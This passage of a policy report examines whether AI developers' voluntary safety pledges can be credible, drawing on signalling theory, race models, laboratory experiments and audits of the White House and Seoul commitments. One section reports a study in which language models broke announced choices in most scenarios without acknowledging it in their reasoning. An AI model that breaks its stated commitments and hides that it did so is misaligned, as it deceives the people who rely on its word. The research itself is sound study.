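| Kind | When the company pays | Effect of later conduct | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Promising in public to test every model |
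| Sunk costs | Now | None | Building a large testing facility |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Funding continued outside checks on its systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers some of the money by keeping its word | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

The examples are adapted from CSET's. In the last one, a developer spends heavily on interpretable models up front. It presumably recovers some of that money if it later submits to close inspection, because interpretable models are easier to inspect, but it gets less for its money if it refuses.

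Real decisions rarely fit a single category of cost. CSET counts Anthropic's delay of the first Claude model as an instalment cost, because the company absorbed the lost revenue and could not get it back. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes a more recent case. In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release to the public because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic gave up public sales while it withheld the model. But it gave selected technology companies access, and the announcement advertised its most capable model yet, so the sacrifice was probably smaller than it looked.

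Whether an audience believes a pledge depends on how much it thinks an impostor would lose by making the same pledge. If B believes an impostor would lose 3 by making A's pledge when the true loss is 6, B will ignore a pledge it ought to trust. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may see these losses differently from governments or from companies in other countries, and that some signals are unintentional.

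### Why spending money may not be enough

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask which of the four kinds could make a promise of restraint credible when the stakes are very high. They model states rather than companies, and ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use vastly superior AI to threaten their survival, so that those adversaries would not attack first. A company that might lose a product launch has much less at stake, but some of the reasoning applies to companies too.

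They are pessimistic about sunk and instalment costs. A restrained state and an aggressive one both want to avoid a preventive war, but the aggressive one gains more from avoiding it because it then goes on to dominate. In the example, suppose being believed is worth 5 to a sincere developer and 7 to an insincere one, which will race ahead while its rivals slow down. A new safety laboratory costs both the same, so the insincere company will match any sum the sincere one is willing to spend, up to 5. Once spent, the money doesn't change what either company prefers to do next.

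The result depends on the insincere company having more to gain, which will not always be true among developers. In the one-round assurance game, a company got 4 if both adopted the standard, 3 by free-riding and 2 if neither adopted. Suppose B visibly spends 1.5 on a testing facility before the two companies choose. If B then free-rides, it gets at most 1.5, when it could have had at least 2 by spending nothing and not adopting. The spending makes sense only if B intends to adopt and hopes for 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. If A follows this reasoning, it should adopt as well. Game theorists call this forward induction, and it partly answers Aumann. However, A must trust B to have thought the matter through, which is a demanding assumption. The reasoning also fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where B does better by not adopting however much it has spent.

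Tying hands does change what the company later prefers, because breaking the promise now carries a penalty. Patell and Guest point out that the penalty has to exceed what even a very aggressive actor would gain. They also describe two ways it can shrink. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that an actor that becomes strong enough no longer cares what its audience thinks. A developer needs customers, recruits and goodwill in government today, but it would need them less if it had a decisive lead, so a promise about how it will handle its most powerful future model is the hardest to believe. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. A chief executive may make a pledge sincerely and then leave, or have a change of mind once the gains from breaking it are within reach.

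Patell and Guest consider the remaining category, reducible costs, among the more promising. Their main example is escrow, in which the party making a promise hands assets to a third party and forfeits them if it breaks the promise. They see three difficulties: deciding when to return the assets, setting an amount large enough to deter but small enough to be politically acceptable, and stopping a powerful owner from taking the assets back. Using computer chips as the assets might ease the first difficulty, because a third party could physically hold them indefinitely while the owner kept using them remotely. A developer could do something similar by running its models in a data centre whose operator had the right to cut it off if it broke its promise.

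Patell and Guest also consider making the forbidden act impossible, for instance by building systems that lack the dangerous abilities. But adversaries would have to verify that no secret system existed elsewhere, which is very hard. A developer that pledges not to train a certain kind of model has the same trouble proving that it hasn't done so.

These signals do not have to produce certainty. Patell and Guest note that adversaries who already doubt that the United States could or would dominate them need much less reassurance. Similarly, a company that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of adopting a standard needs only a weak signal to raise that estimate to 2/3.

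### A race with cheats in it

So far the penalty for a false pledge has been a number picked for the example. Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira put cheats and penalties into a race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two developers compete for a prize of 10,000 points, which goes to whoever first completes 100 steps of development. In each round a company works safely or unsafely. Safe work costs 1 point and moves it forward one step. Unsafe work costs nothing and moves it 1.5 steps. The two also divide 4 points of revenue per round in proportion to their speed. If *b* is the revenue, *c* the cost of safety and *s* the speed of unsafe work, a company earns this in each round before the prize:

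| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Works safely** | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| **Works unsafely** | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

The prize dwarfs these sums. Spread over the race it is worth 100 points a round, or 150 to an unsafe winner, who finishes in two thirds of the time. Companies that work in the same way share it, and an unsafe company beats a safe one outright. With a 60% risk that a disaster wipes out an unsafe company's earnings, the average payoffs per round are:

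| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Works safely** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Works unsafely** | 61 | 30.8 |

In the earlier model of a short race, the dilemma zone runs from a risk of about 0.33 to about 0.78, limits given by the formulas 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). Within this zone, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about two thirds. Above that they face an assurance game, but the population still tends to end up unsafe.

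Before a race, each company can now offer a pledge to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both make it, and making it carries a cost. There are five strategies (the names here are plainer than the original labels):

| Strategy | Pledges? | Against a rival that pledges | Against a rival that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing pledger | Yes | Safe, and slows down a cheat | Unsafe |
| Plain pledger | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
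| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Unpledged safe developer | No | Safe | Safe |

Punishment slows the company that cheats. An honest company that punishes a cheat also loses some speed itself, but an outside institution such as the European Union can punish without slowing any other company, so in that case the model doesn't have to include pledgers who punish. In the simulations, 100 companies met in pairs, tended to copy successful strategies and occasionally tried one at random.

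With peer punishment, open risk-takers dominated when the risk was low, punishing pledgers took over in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and unpledged safe developers dominated at higher risks. The comparison with a rule that punishes all unsafe work, pledge or no pledge, depends on what punishment costs:

| Disaster risk | Punishing all unsafe work | Punishing only broken pledges |
|---|---|---|
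| Below 0.33 | Cheap, strong punishment suppresses risk-taking that benefits the companies | Open risk-takers carry on |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Unsafe work stays common in much of the zone if punishment is expensive | Less unsafe work, especially in the lower part |
| Above 0.78 | Safe work dominates | Safe work dominates |

Punishing a cheat also slows the honest company, and the size of that slowdown can decide who wins. In the main setting, the honest company moves at speed 1, and punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If the honest company loses 0.3 by punishing, it continues at 0.7 and wins. If it loses 1, it stops and the cheat still gets the prize, though it takes about three times as long. When punishment was this inefficient, some cheats survived in the simulations. Pledges still reduced unsafe work, because pledgers work safely only with other pledgers, so companies that openly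 take risks cannot exploit them.

Institutional punishment gave similar results. Halving its strength, so that a cheating company slowed only to about the speed of a safe one, made pledges less effective in the dilemma zone. Han (2022) reports in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, an overview of related work, that a large enough compensation payment gets rid of companies that pledge falsely.

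Like sanctioned pledges, rewards for safe companies offer a way to avoid punishing too much. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe companies speed each other up by sharing knowledge or staff. These rewards did not suppress worthwhile risk-taking when the risk was low, but in the dilemma zone they usually reduced unsafe work less than punishment did.

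"Over-regulation" has a narrow meaning in these models, which leave out harm to outsiders. A disaster destroys only the risk-taker's own earnings, so a 30% chance of disaster counts as acceptable. If each disaster also did outsiders ten times as much damage as the prize is worth, safe work would be better for everyone taken together at any risk above about 3%, instead of 33%. Punishing only broken pledges would then leave developers who never pledged free to take risks between 3% and 33%, which the public would want stopped. For a developer whose failures could hurt millions of people, the freedom not to pledge looks more like a gap in the scheme than an advantage.

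### Hidden cheating and more than two rivals

In the model, a company always sees what its rival did in the previous round. If cheating could stay hidden, then under the form of peer punishment that burdens the punisher less, a company that cheated unnoticed for 37 rounds would win the race despite being punished afterward. It would need 67 rounds to finish if it were never punished, so its rival has to discover the cheating by a little past the halfway point. Han and colleagues report that their results hold if unsafe companies risk detection in each round and lose that round's earnings when caught. However, this adds a second penalty and does not test what happens when the punisher misses the breach.

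The size of the penalty is at least as doubtful. Han and colleagues suggest reporting an unsafe company to the authorities and the media, or refusing to collaborate with it, as real ways to slow it down. Neither seems likely to cut a frontier developer's speed by two thirds, though taking away its chips might.

Pairing the companies off causes a different problem. A punishing pledger can work safely against one rival and unsafely against the next. A frontier developer cannot do this, because it releases the same model into a market that contains all its rivals. If five companies pledge and a sixth refuses, the five must each choose a single pace, and they can avoid exploitation by the sixth only if they stop being safe with each other. The researchers expect races with more players to give the same qualitative results, but leave pledges among many companies to future work.

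*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Labs that arrive earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that period. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals partly slow down too, and the risk falls by less than under the common rule.

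The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats them as illustrations, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size. In this model, a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab. Gan adds that the White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so even full compliance would leave each lab with as much reason to hurry as before.

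### When a believable pledge backfires

A believable pledge to work safely whatever a rival does can invite exploitation or secure cooperation, depending on how dangerous the rival thinks unsafe work is. In Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira's model of a race, a company that is certain its rival will work safely earns 61 by cutting corners and 51 by working safely too, if the risk of disaster is 60%. It therefore does better by taking advantage of the pledge. At a 70% risk, it would earn only about 46 by cutting corners, so it would work safely.

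Free-riding can also happen between a supplier and its customer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of a general-purpose system and a specialist company that adapts it, both of which can invest in safety. In some cases, when the law sets a low minimum for safety, the developer cuts its own investment and the finished product only just meets the minimum, which makes it less safe than it would be without the law. In other cases, minimum standards raise both safety and profits because each company can rely on the other to do its part. The model is about regulation, but a specialist's believable pledge to reach a modest standard could plausibly tempt its supplier to invest less in safety too.

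A reliable signal also exposes the companies that do not send it. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is sincere, which is just enough for A to adopt the common standard from the assurance game. A pledge that only sincere companies would make is then introduced, and B does not make it. A now expects B not to adopt the standard, so A abandons it too. That is sensible for A, but it leaves no company meeting the standard, whereas A would have met it without the pledge.

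Finally, even believable pledges face the objection that they restrain only careful companies. Anthropic gives this as a reason for not pausing alone in its 2026 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the world could end up less safe. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint instead lowers the total risk somewhat. But Gan assumes that every lab puts the same effort into safety, so which lab is ahead doesn't affect safety. Anthropic's argument requires the careful developer to be so much safer than its rivals that its loss of influence outweighs the benefit of a slower race. Any developer would like to believe this about itself, and outsiders have little means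 of checking whether it is true.

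## Experiments on races, promises and pledges

The models in the last two sections assume how rivals respond to each other. Experiments can test those assumptions on people.

### A race without words

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a version of the race that Han and colleagues modelled. They recruited participants online, paired them anonymously and asked each to run a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The payoffs per round were the same as in the earlier model.

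A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Winners, but not losers, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

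The players saw each other's moves, earnings, risk and position after each round, but they could not send messages or make pledges. The results therefore cover people's responses to a rival's actions but not to a rival's promises.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a separate gambling task to predict who would play unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, those in the 60% and 90% groups both played unsafe about 56% of the time from the second round on.

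The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members played unsafe more often, about 64% of the time. But 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the groups differed in nationality as well as in the risk they faced. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in unsafe play is not statistically significant.

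The game's rules may help explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. Suppose a rival plays safe throughout a nine-round race. A player who does the same earns 59 points, 1 from each round and 50 from the shared prize. A single unsafe move wins the whole prize, with a setback risk of less than 7% if the maximum is 60% and of 10% if the maximum is 90%. On average, a player who makes one therefore earns about 103 points under the lower maximum and 99 under the higher one. Even if a player sincerely promised to play "mostly safe" in this game, the other player could still lose the prize to a single unsafe move.

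When the registered tests failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. If a player had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607 in a logistic regression). For someone otherwise equally likely to play safe or unsafe, that would raise the chance of an unsafe move from 50% to about 65%. However, the type of regression they had registered in advance gives a coefficient of only 0.282, which would raise the chance to 57% and is just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). That regression accounts for some pairs playing unsafe more often than others throughout, so part of the larger estimate may reflect differences between pairs.

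The evidence that players take more risks when they fall behind is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it stops being significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. The effect also disappears among players who had just played unsafe.

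If rivals do tend to copy unsafe acts, a pledge that prevented the first one could prevent several more. The researchers suggest credible commitments as one remedy, but they list commitment, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns as subjects for future experiments.

### Language models in the same race

Simulated players would be a cheap way to run such tests if they behaved like people. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), seven language models played the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%) played unsafe less often than people, and the three Gemini models (73% to 83%) did so more often.

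Even when their averages were similar, people and models played differently. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the people but only two in Claude Opus 5's games. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of the patterns. The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move, but it was almost useless for predicting GPT-5-nano's.

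The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Telling a model to act as a highly risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one raised its unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. Among people, measured risk attitudes predicted almost nothing. In a separate check, Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A simulated test of pledges using such models could produce almost any result, depending on the model and the prompt. The models in this race also could not communicate.

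### Announcements between two players

Experiments that did let players send messages have mostly used simpler games. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) studied an assurance game in which one option always earned a player 800 points. The cooperative option earned each player 1,000 if both chose it and earned nothing for a player who chose it alone. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players cooperated 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one of them could announce an intention, and 90% when both could. In *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, Crawford (1998) interprets the messages as reassurance for players who want to cooperate but fear doing so alone.

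This game was an easy test for announcements, because a player who did not intend to cooperate got 800 whatever the other did and so had no reason to lie. Aumann's objection concerns games in which such a player gains by misleading the other. Charness tested this objection with students in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, one player in each pair marked a slip of paper to show which option they intended to play. The players were anonymous and changed partners at random, so they had little reason to protect a reputation. Each player got 90 if both cooperated and 70 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version of the game, and the other got 80.

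With these announcements, both players cooperated 86% of the time, compared with 16% without them. Senders who announced cooperation kept their word 94% of the time, and receivers trusted them equally often. Cooperating was worthwhile only if the other player was likely enough to cooperate. That threshold ranged from 2/3 to 7/8 across the three versions, with no appreciable effect on the results. The announcements must therefore have conveyed something, contrary to Aumann's argument.

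Charness then raised the free-rider's payoff to 120, which turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Senders still announced cooperation 79% of the time, but only about one in ten of them then cooperated. The rest broke a written promise for the equivalent of 20 to 40 US cents. Fewer than one in ten receivers cooperated after receiving the promise. Charness did not run the dilemma without messages, so the experiment cannot show whether announcements helped slightly, but they clearly did not solve the problem.

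| Game | Messages | Both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance game (Cooper and colleagues) | None | 0% |
| | One-way | 53% |
| | Two-way | 90% |
| Assurance game with a reason to mislead (Charness) | None | 16% |
| | One-way, before the sender chooses | 86% |
| | One-way, after the sender chooses | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma (Charness) | One-way, before the sender chooses | 2% |

The 38% comes from a version that tested Farrell's point about timing. Senders had to choose an action before writing their message, and receivers knew this. Senders announced cooperation 82% of the time, but only 57% of those announcements were true. Nearly everyone cooperated in two of the six groups, and almost nobody did in two others. By the most cautious statistical test, the results differed significantly from those of the version in which the message came first, but not from those of the version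 without messages.

Announcements do not always work well in assurance games. In an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton that both Charness and Crawford describe, players earned 1,000 each if both cooperated and 700 each if both refused, while a player who refused when the other cooperated earned 900. When both players could send messages, they announced cooperation 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. Even after both had promised to cooperate, players did so only half the time. When the same researchers repeated the game from Cooper and colleagues, in which nobody gained by lying, the figure was 96%.

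Yet when Charness used the Clark payoffs with one-way written messages, both players cooperated 84% of the time. Charness suggests several possible reasons, including the use of paper instead of computers, the confusion that two simultaneous messages can cause, and different expectations among the students, but nobody knows which one mattered. AI developers usually gain when a rival slows down, whatever they plan to do themselves, so their situation is closer to these games than to the easy one.

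Two-way messages also help less when the players disagree about what to coordinate on. In the game where a couple chooses between an opera and a prize fight, Crawford reports that pairs coordinated 41% of the time without messages, 55% with one round of two-way messages and 63% with several rounds. With one-way messages, they coordinated 95% of the time, almost always on the speaker's favourite.

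A suggestion from outside can work better. Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio in which players could not talk but heard a public, non-binding suggestion. When it pointed to an outcome that was efficient and treated both players equally, they coordinated 98% of the time, up from 40% without a suggestion. When it favoured one of them, the rate was only 16%. Companies may therefore be more likely to coordinate on a standard drafted by a neutral body than on one the leading company wrote for itself.

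### Pledges in groups

Promises look more effective in other experiments on social dilemmas, which are games like the prisoner's dilemma but often with more players. Charness cites Isaac and Walker (1988), who found communication very effective in a game where people decide how much to contribute to a shared benefit. Dawes and colleagues (1977) found that talking in person significantly increased contributions in a similar dilemma. Charness suggests that people may feel more bound by a personal agreement because breaking it violates a social norm. The heads of AI developers do talk to each other, but a published safety framework is more like the slip of paper than a personal agreement.

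The experiment closest to a system of public pledges comes from climate policy. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) wanted to know whether the review process in the Paris Agreement would make countries do more. They put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of five. Each student had 5 black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, which they could keep or contribute to the group.

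Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each member. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer out of 100, everyone lost €20 in a catastrophe. Each further chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100 chips. Above 50 chips, contributing a red chip was therefore worth 45 cents to the student who gave it up and €2.25 to the whole group. A purely selfish player would keep the chip, although everyone would do better if all contributed.

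The students first each proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. Each student then publicly pledged a number of chips. They contributed in two stages and saw each other's contributions after each stage. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

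Review raised the targets and, less clearly, the pledges. Its effect on contributions was smaller and uncertain. Contributions increased most with grading at the end, averaging 19% more than without review. This lowered the average chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.112). In the other two versions with review, the increase was smaller and well within what chance could produce. In all four versions, average contributions were below average pledges, which were below the target.

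The students made pledges in every version of the experiment, so it tests the effect of adding a review but cannot show what would have happened without any pledges. Students who pledged little almost always gave little, but those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. The others seem to have understood this, since for each extra chip that the rest of the group pledged on average, a student expected only about half a chip more from them. Students who expected more from the others also gave more, by about 0.8 chips for each extra chip they expected.

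| Chips the group contributed | Groups | Average target | Average total pledged | Average number of free-riders in the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 11 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 0.09 |
| 51 to 74 | 22 | 91.4 | 84.6 | 0.41 |
| 50 or fewer | 6 | 85.3 | 74.5 | 1.66 |

The six groups that made catastrophe certain had pledged about 75 chips on average, 50% more than the threshold. The biggest difference between them and the other groups was that more of their members gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. Other members saw this and cut their own contributions in the second stage. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that one or two such players virtually guarantee a bad result. This matches the worry that one developer's refusal to adopt a standard could stop the rest from adopting it.

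When the students graded each other at the end, they judged broken pledges harshly. If two students had contributed the same amount, the one who had pledged more got a worse grade. A company that expects critics to do the same has a reason to promise less, and a bad grade may not be enough to make it do more. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review harmed cooperation and recommend combining it with other measures, such as trade arrangements that reward participants.

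### When language models make the promises

Two experiments have let language models talk or made them announce a choice. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested pairs of small open models in ten rounds of four different games, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. Messages raised the rate of mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

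That seems to contradict what Charness found in the prisoner's dilemma, but the messages may have helped confused models settle on one option more than they built trust. The increase was similar in a game where cooperating is best whatever the other player does, so sensible players would not have needed to talk. Two of the four models also switched between options in more than 90% of rounds when they had no messages.

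Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each scenario, the researchers assigned a public announcement to a model, showed it the other players' announcements and let it choose in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, usually without acknowledging in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the scenarios covered every possible combination of announcements, including promises that no sensible player would have made, and some of the breaches left the group no worse off. Models may also treat promises they make themselves differently from those assigned to them.

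### From participants to companies

The participants in these studies were students or online workers playing for a few pounds, whereas a frontier developer has investors, a board and thousands of staff. The results may overstate how well pledges work between companies, because an individual may feel guilt that a company does not, and a company can gain far more by breaking a promise. But they may also understate it, because the players were usually anonymous and had no reputation to lose. A company makes its pledges under its own name and will need customers, recruits and regulators to believe its next pledge. Charness also expects reputation to make coordination easier outside the laboratory.

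In other respects, conditions in the laboratory were more favorable to pledges than those in the AI industry. When a student promised to play B or to contribute 12 chips, the other players soon learned with certainty whether the student had kept the promise. Rivals cannot observe most of what happens inside an AI developer, and many real pledges are so vague that no action would clearly break them. Barrett and Dannenberg note that the pledges countries made before the Paris conference were in different units, which made them hard to compare, whereas their students all pledged chips. If review has only a small effect when everyone can see what the others do, it will probably not do better on its own when companies can hide what they do.

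The percentages are therefore unlikely to carry over to companies, but the differences between conditions may. Changing the payoffs reduced the share of kept promises from 94% to about 10% among students at the same university using the same paper slips. This supports the theoretical claim that announcements help most when each side already wants to cooperate if the other does, but it does not establish whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are in that position.

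A more direct test would add pledges to the race experiment. Researchers could randomly assign pairs to one of three conditions: no communication, the option to announce that they will play safe, or the same option with a fine for breaking their word. They could also hide each player's moves for several rounds, as companies hide their internal progress. If announcements alone reduced unsafe play, that would support Amodei's view that examples and reputation can do much to encourage safe behaviour. If only the fines reduced it, the case for sanctions would be stronger. The experiment would also need a disaster that hurts both players, because in the existing version an unsafe winner can ruin only itself.

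## Whether companies kept their pledges

The evidence on whether AI developers have kept their pledges comes mostly from what they publish about themselves. Several research groups have turned the pledges into checklists and scored companies on them, and their results depend a good deal on how they treated missing information.

### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They scored all 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024.

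| What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| To have insiders and outsiders attack models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| To share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| To protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% |
| To reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| To mark AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks | 4 | 92% |
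| To report on what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | 7 | 64% |
| To research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| To apply AI to society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

This promise covered different models depending on when a company signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 made commitments about models more powerful than GPT-4 and anything else then on the market. The companies that signed in September made commitments about models more powerful than their own best existing model.

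Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. They used only documents the companies had released, not leaks or press reports. The average score was 53% (52% in Wang and colleagues' published abstract). OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

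Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero. (One chart in the paper gives Palantir full marks here instead of zero, which would raise the average from 17% to 23%.)

A company could score zero on an indicator and still have kept its promise. One indicator on model weights is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who plans to steal a model. Only Anthropic got this point, because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions such a programme. Google got a zero because it had published no clear evidence of one for its Gemini models. IBM sells related security services, but it also got a zero because it did not say whether it uses them on its own models. Either company may have had an excellent programme. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged signatories to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues accept that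 a company may have good reasons not to disclose its security measures.

Some points are just as uninformative. Anthropic made no models that generate sound or images, so it got all four points for watermarking by default, as did several other companies. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

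### Why Frontier Model Forum members scored highest

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten signatories. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies carry out voluntary commitments, so membership may have helped these companies keep their pledges.

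But its members differed from the other companies from the start. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, the same month they signed the commitments. They were already leading developers with large safety and policy staffs, while some of the other signatories hardly develop models. A company that trains frontier models has more reason to join such a body and more safety work to report.

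The scoring also favours members a little. Two indicators are about exchanging non-public information with other companies, and all six members got both points by belonging to the Forum. The other companies averaged 0.4 points on these two indicators. This difference accounts for about 5 percentage points of the 34-point gap.

Forum membership also makes it hard to interpret the higher scores of early signatories, because six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 were members by the time of the scoring. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the 45% average of the companies that signed in September. One company is limited evidence, but its score does not support the idea that signing early raised the scores.

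### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises to the British and South Korean governments. Four more had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below the thresholds. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe this wording as a strong pre-commitment in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

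This promise goes further on paper than anything in the White House text. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", so it can make the promise easier to keep by setting high ones. The companies also promised transparency, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* points out that they may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or give away too many commercial secrets.

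One part of the pledge was easy to check. According to the UK government, every signatory would publish a safety framework and set its thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, kept a list of the signatories that had done so. The first figure below comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the second from an early copy of its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the third from *Common Elements* (2025) and the last from Zhang and colleagues.

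| Date | Signatories | Signatories with a published framework |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 16 | 3 |
| Early 2025 | 20 | 11 |
| March 2025 | 20 | 12 |
| December 2025 | 20 | 12 |

The first three were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had published their frameworks before they signed. Nvidia was the twelfth. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. The remaining six (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published no such framework.

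The latest full count dates from December 2025, and some of the gaps lasted beyond it. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one.

The companies had promised more than publishing a framework. On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 signatories had missed at least one part of the pledge. Its examples included Meta and xAI, which both appear in METR's count for early 2025, although xAI's document was still a draft at that point.

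None of the three Chinese signatories has a framework. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed separate domestic safety commitments in December 2024, promising to assess models before release. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey that found only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

### What the frameworks promise

Companies could all publish safety frameworks that have little in common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the contents of 12 companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

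They also calculated that a company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, which they call the peer ceiling.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

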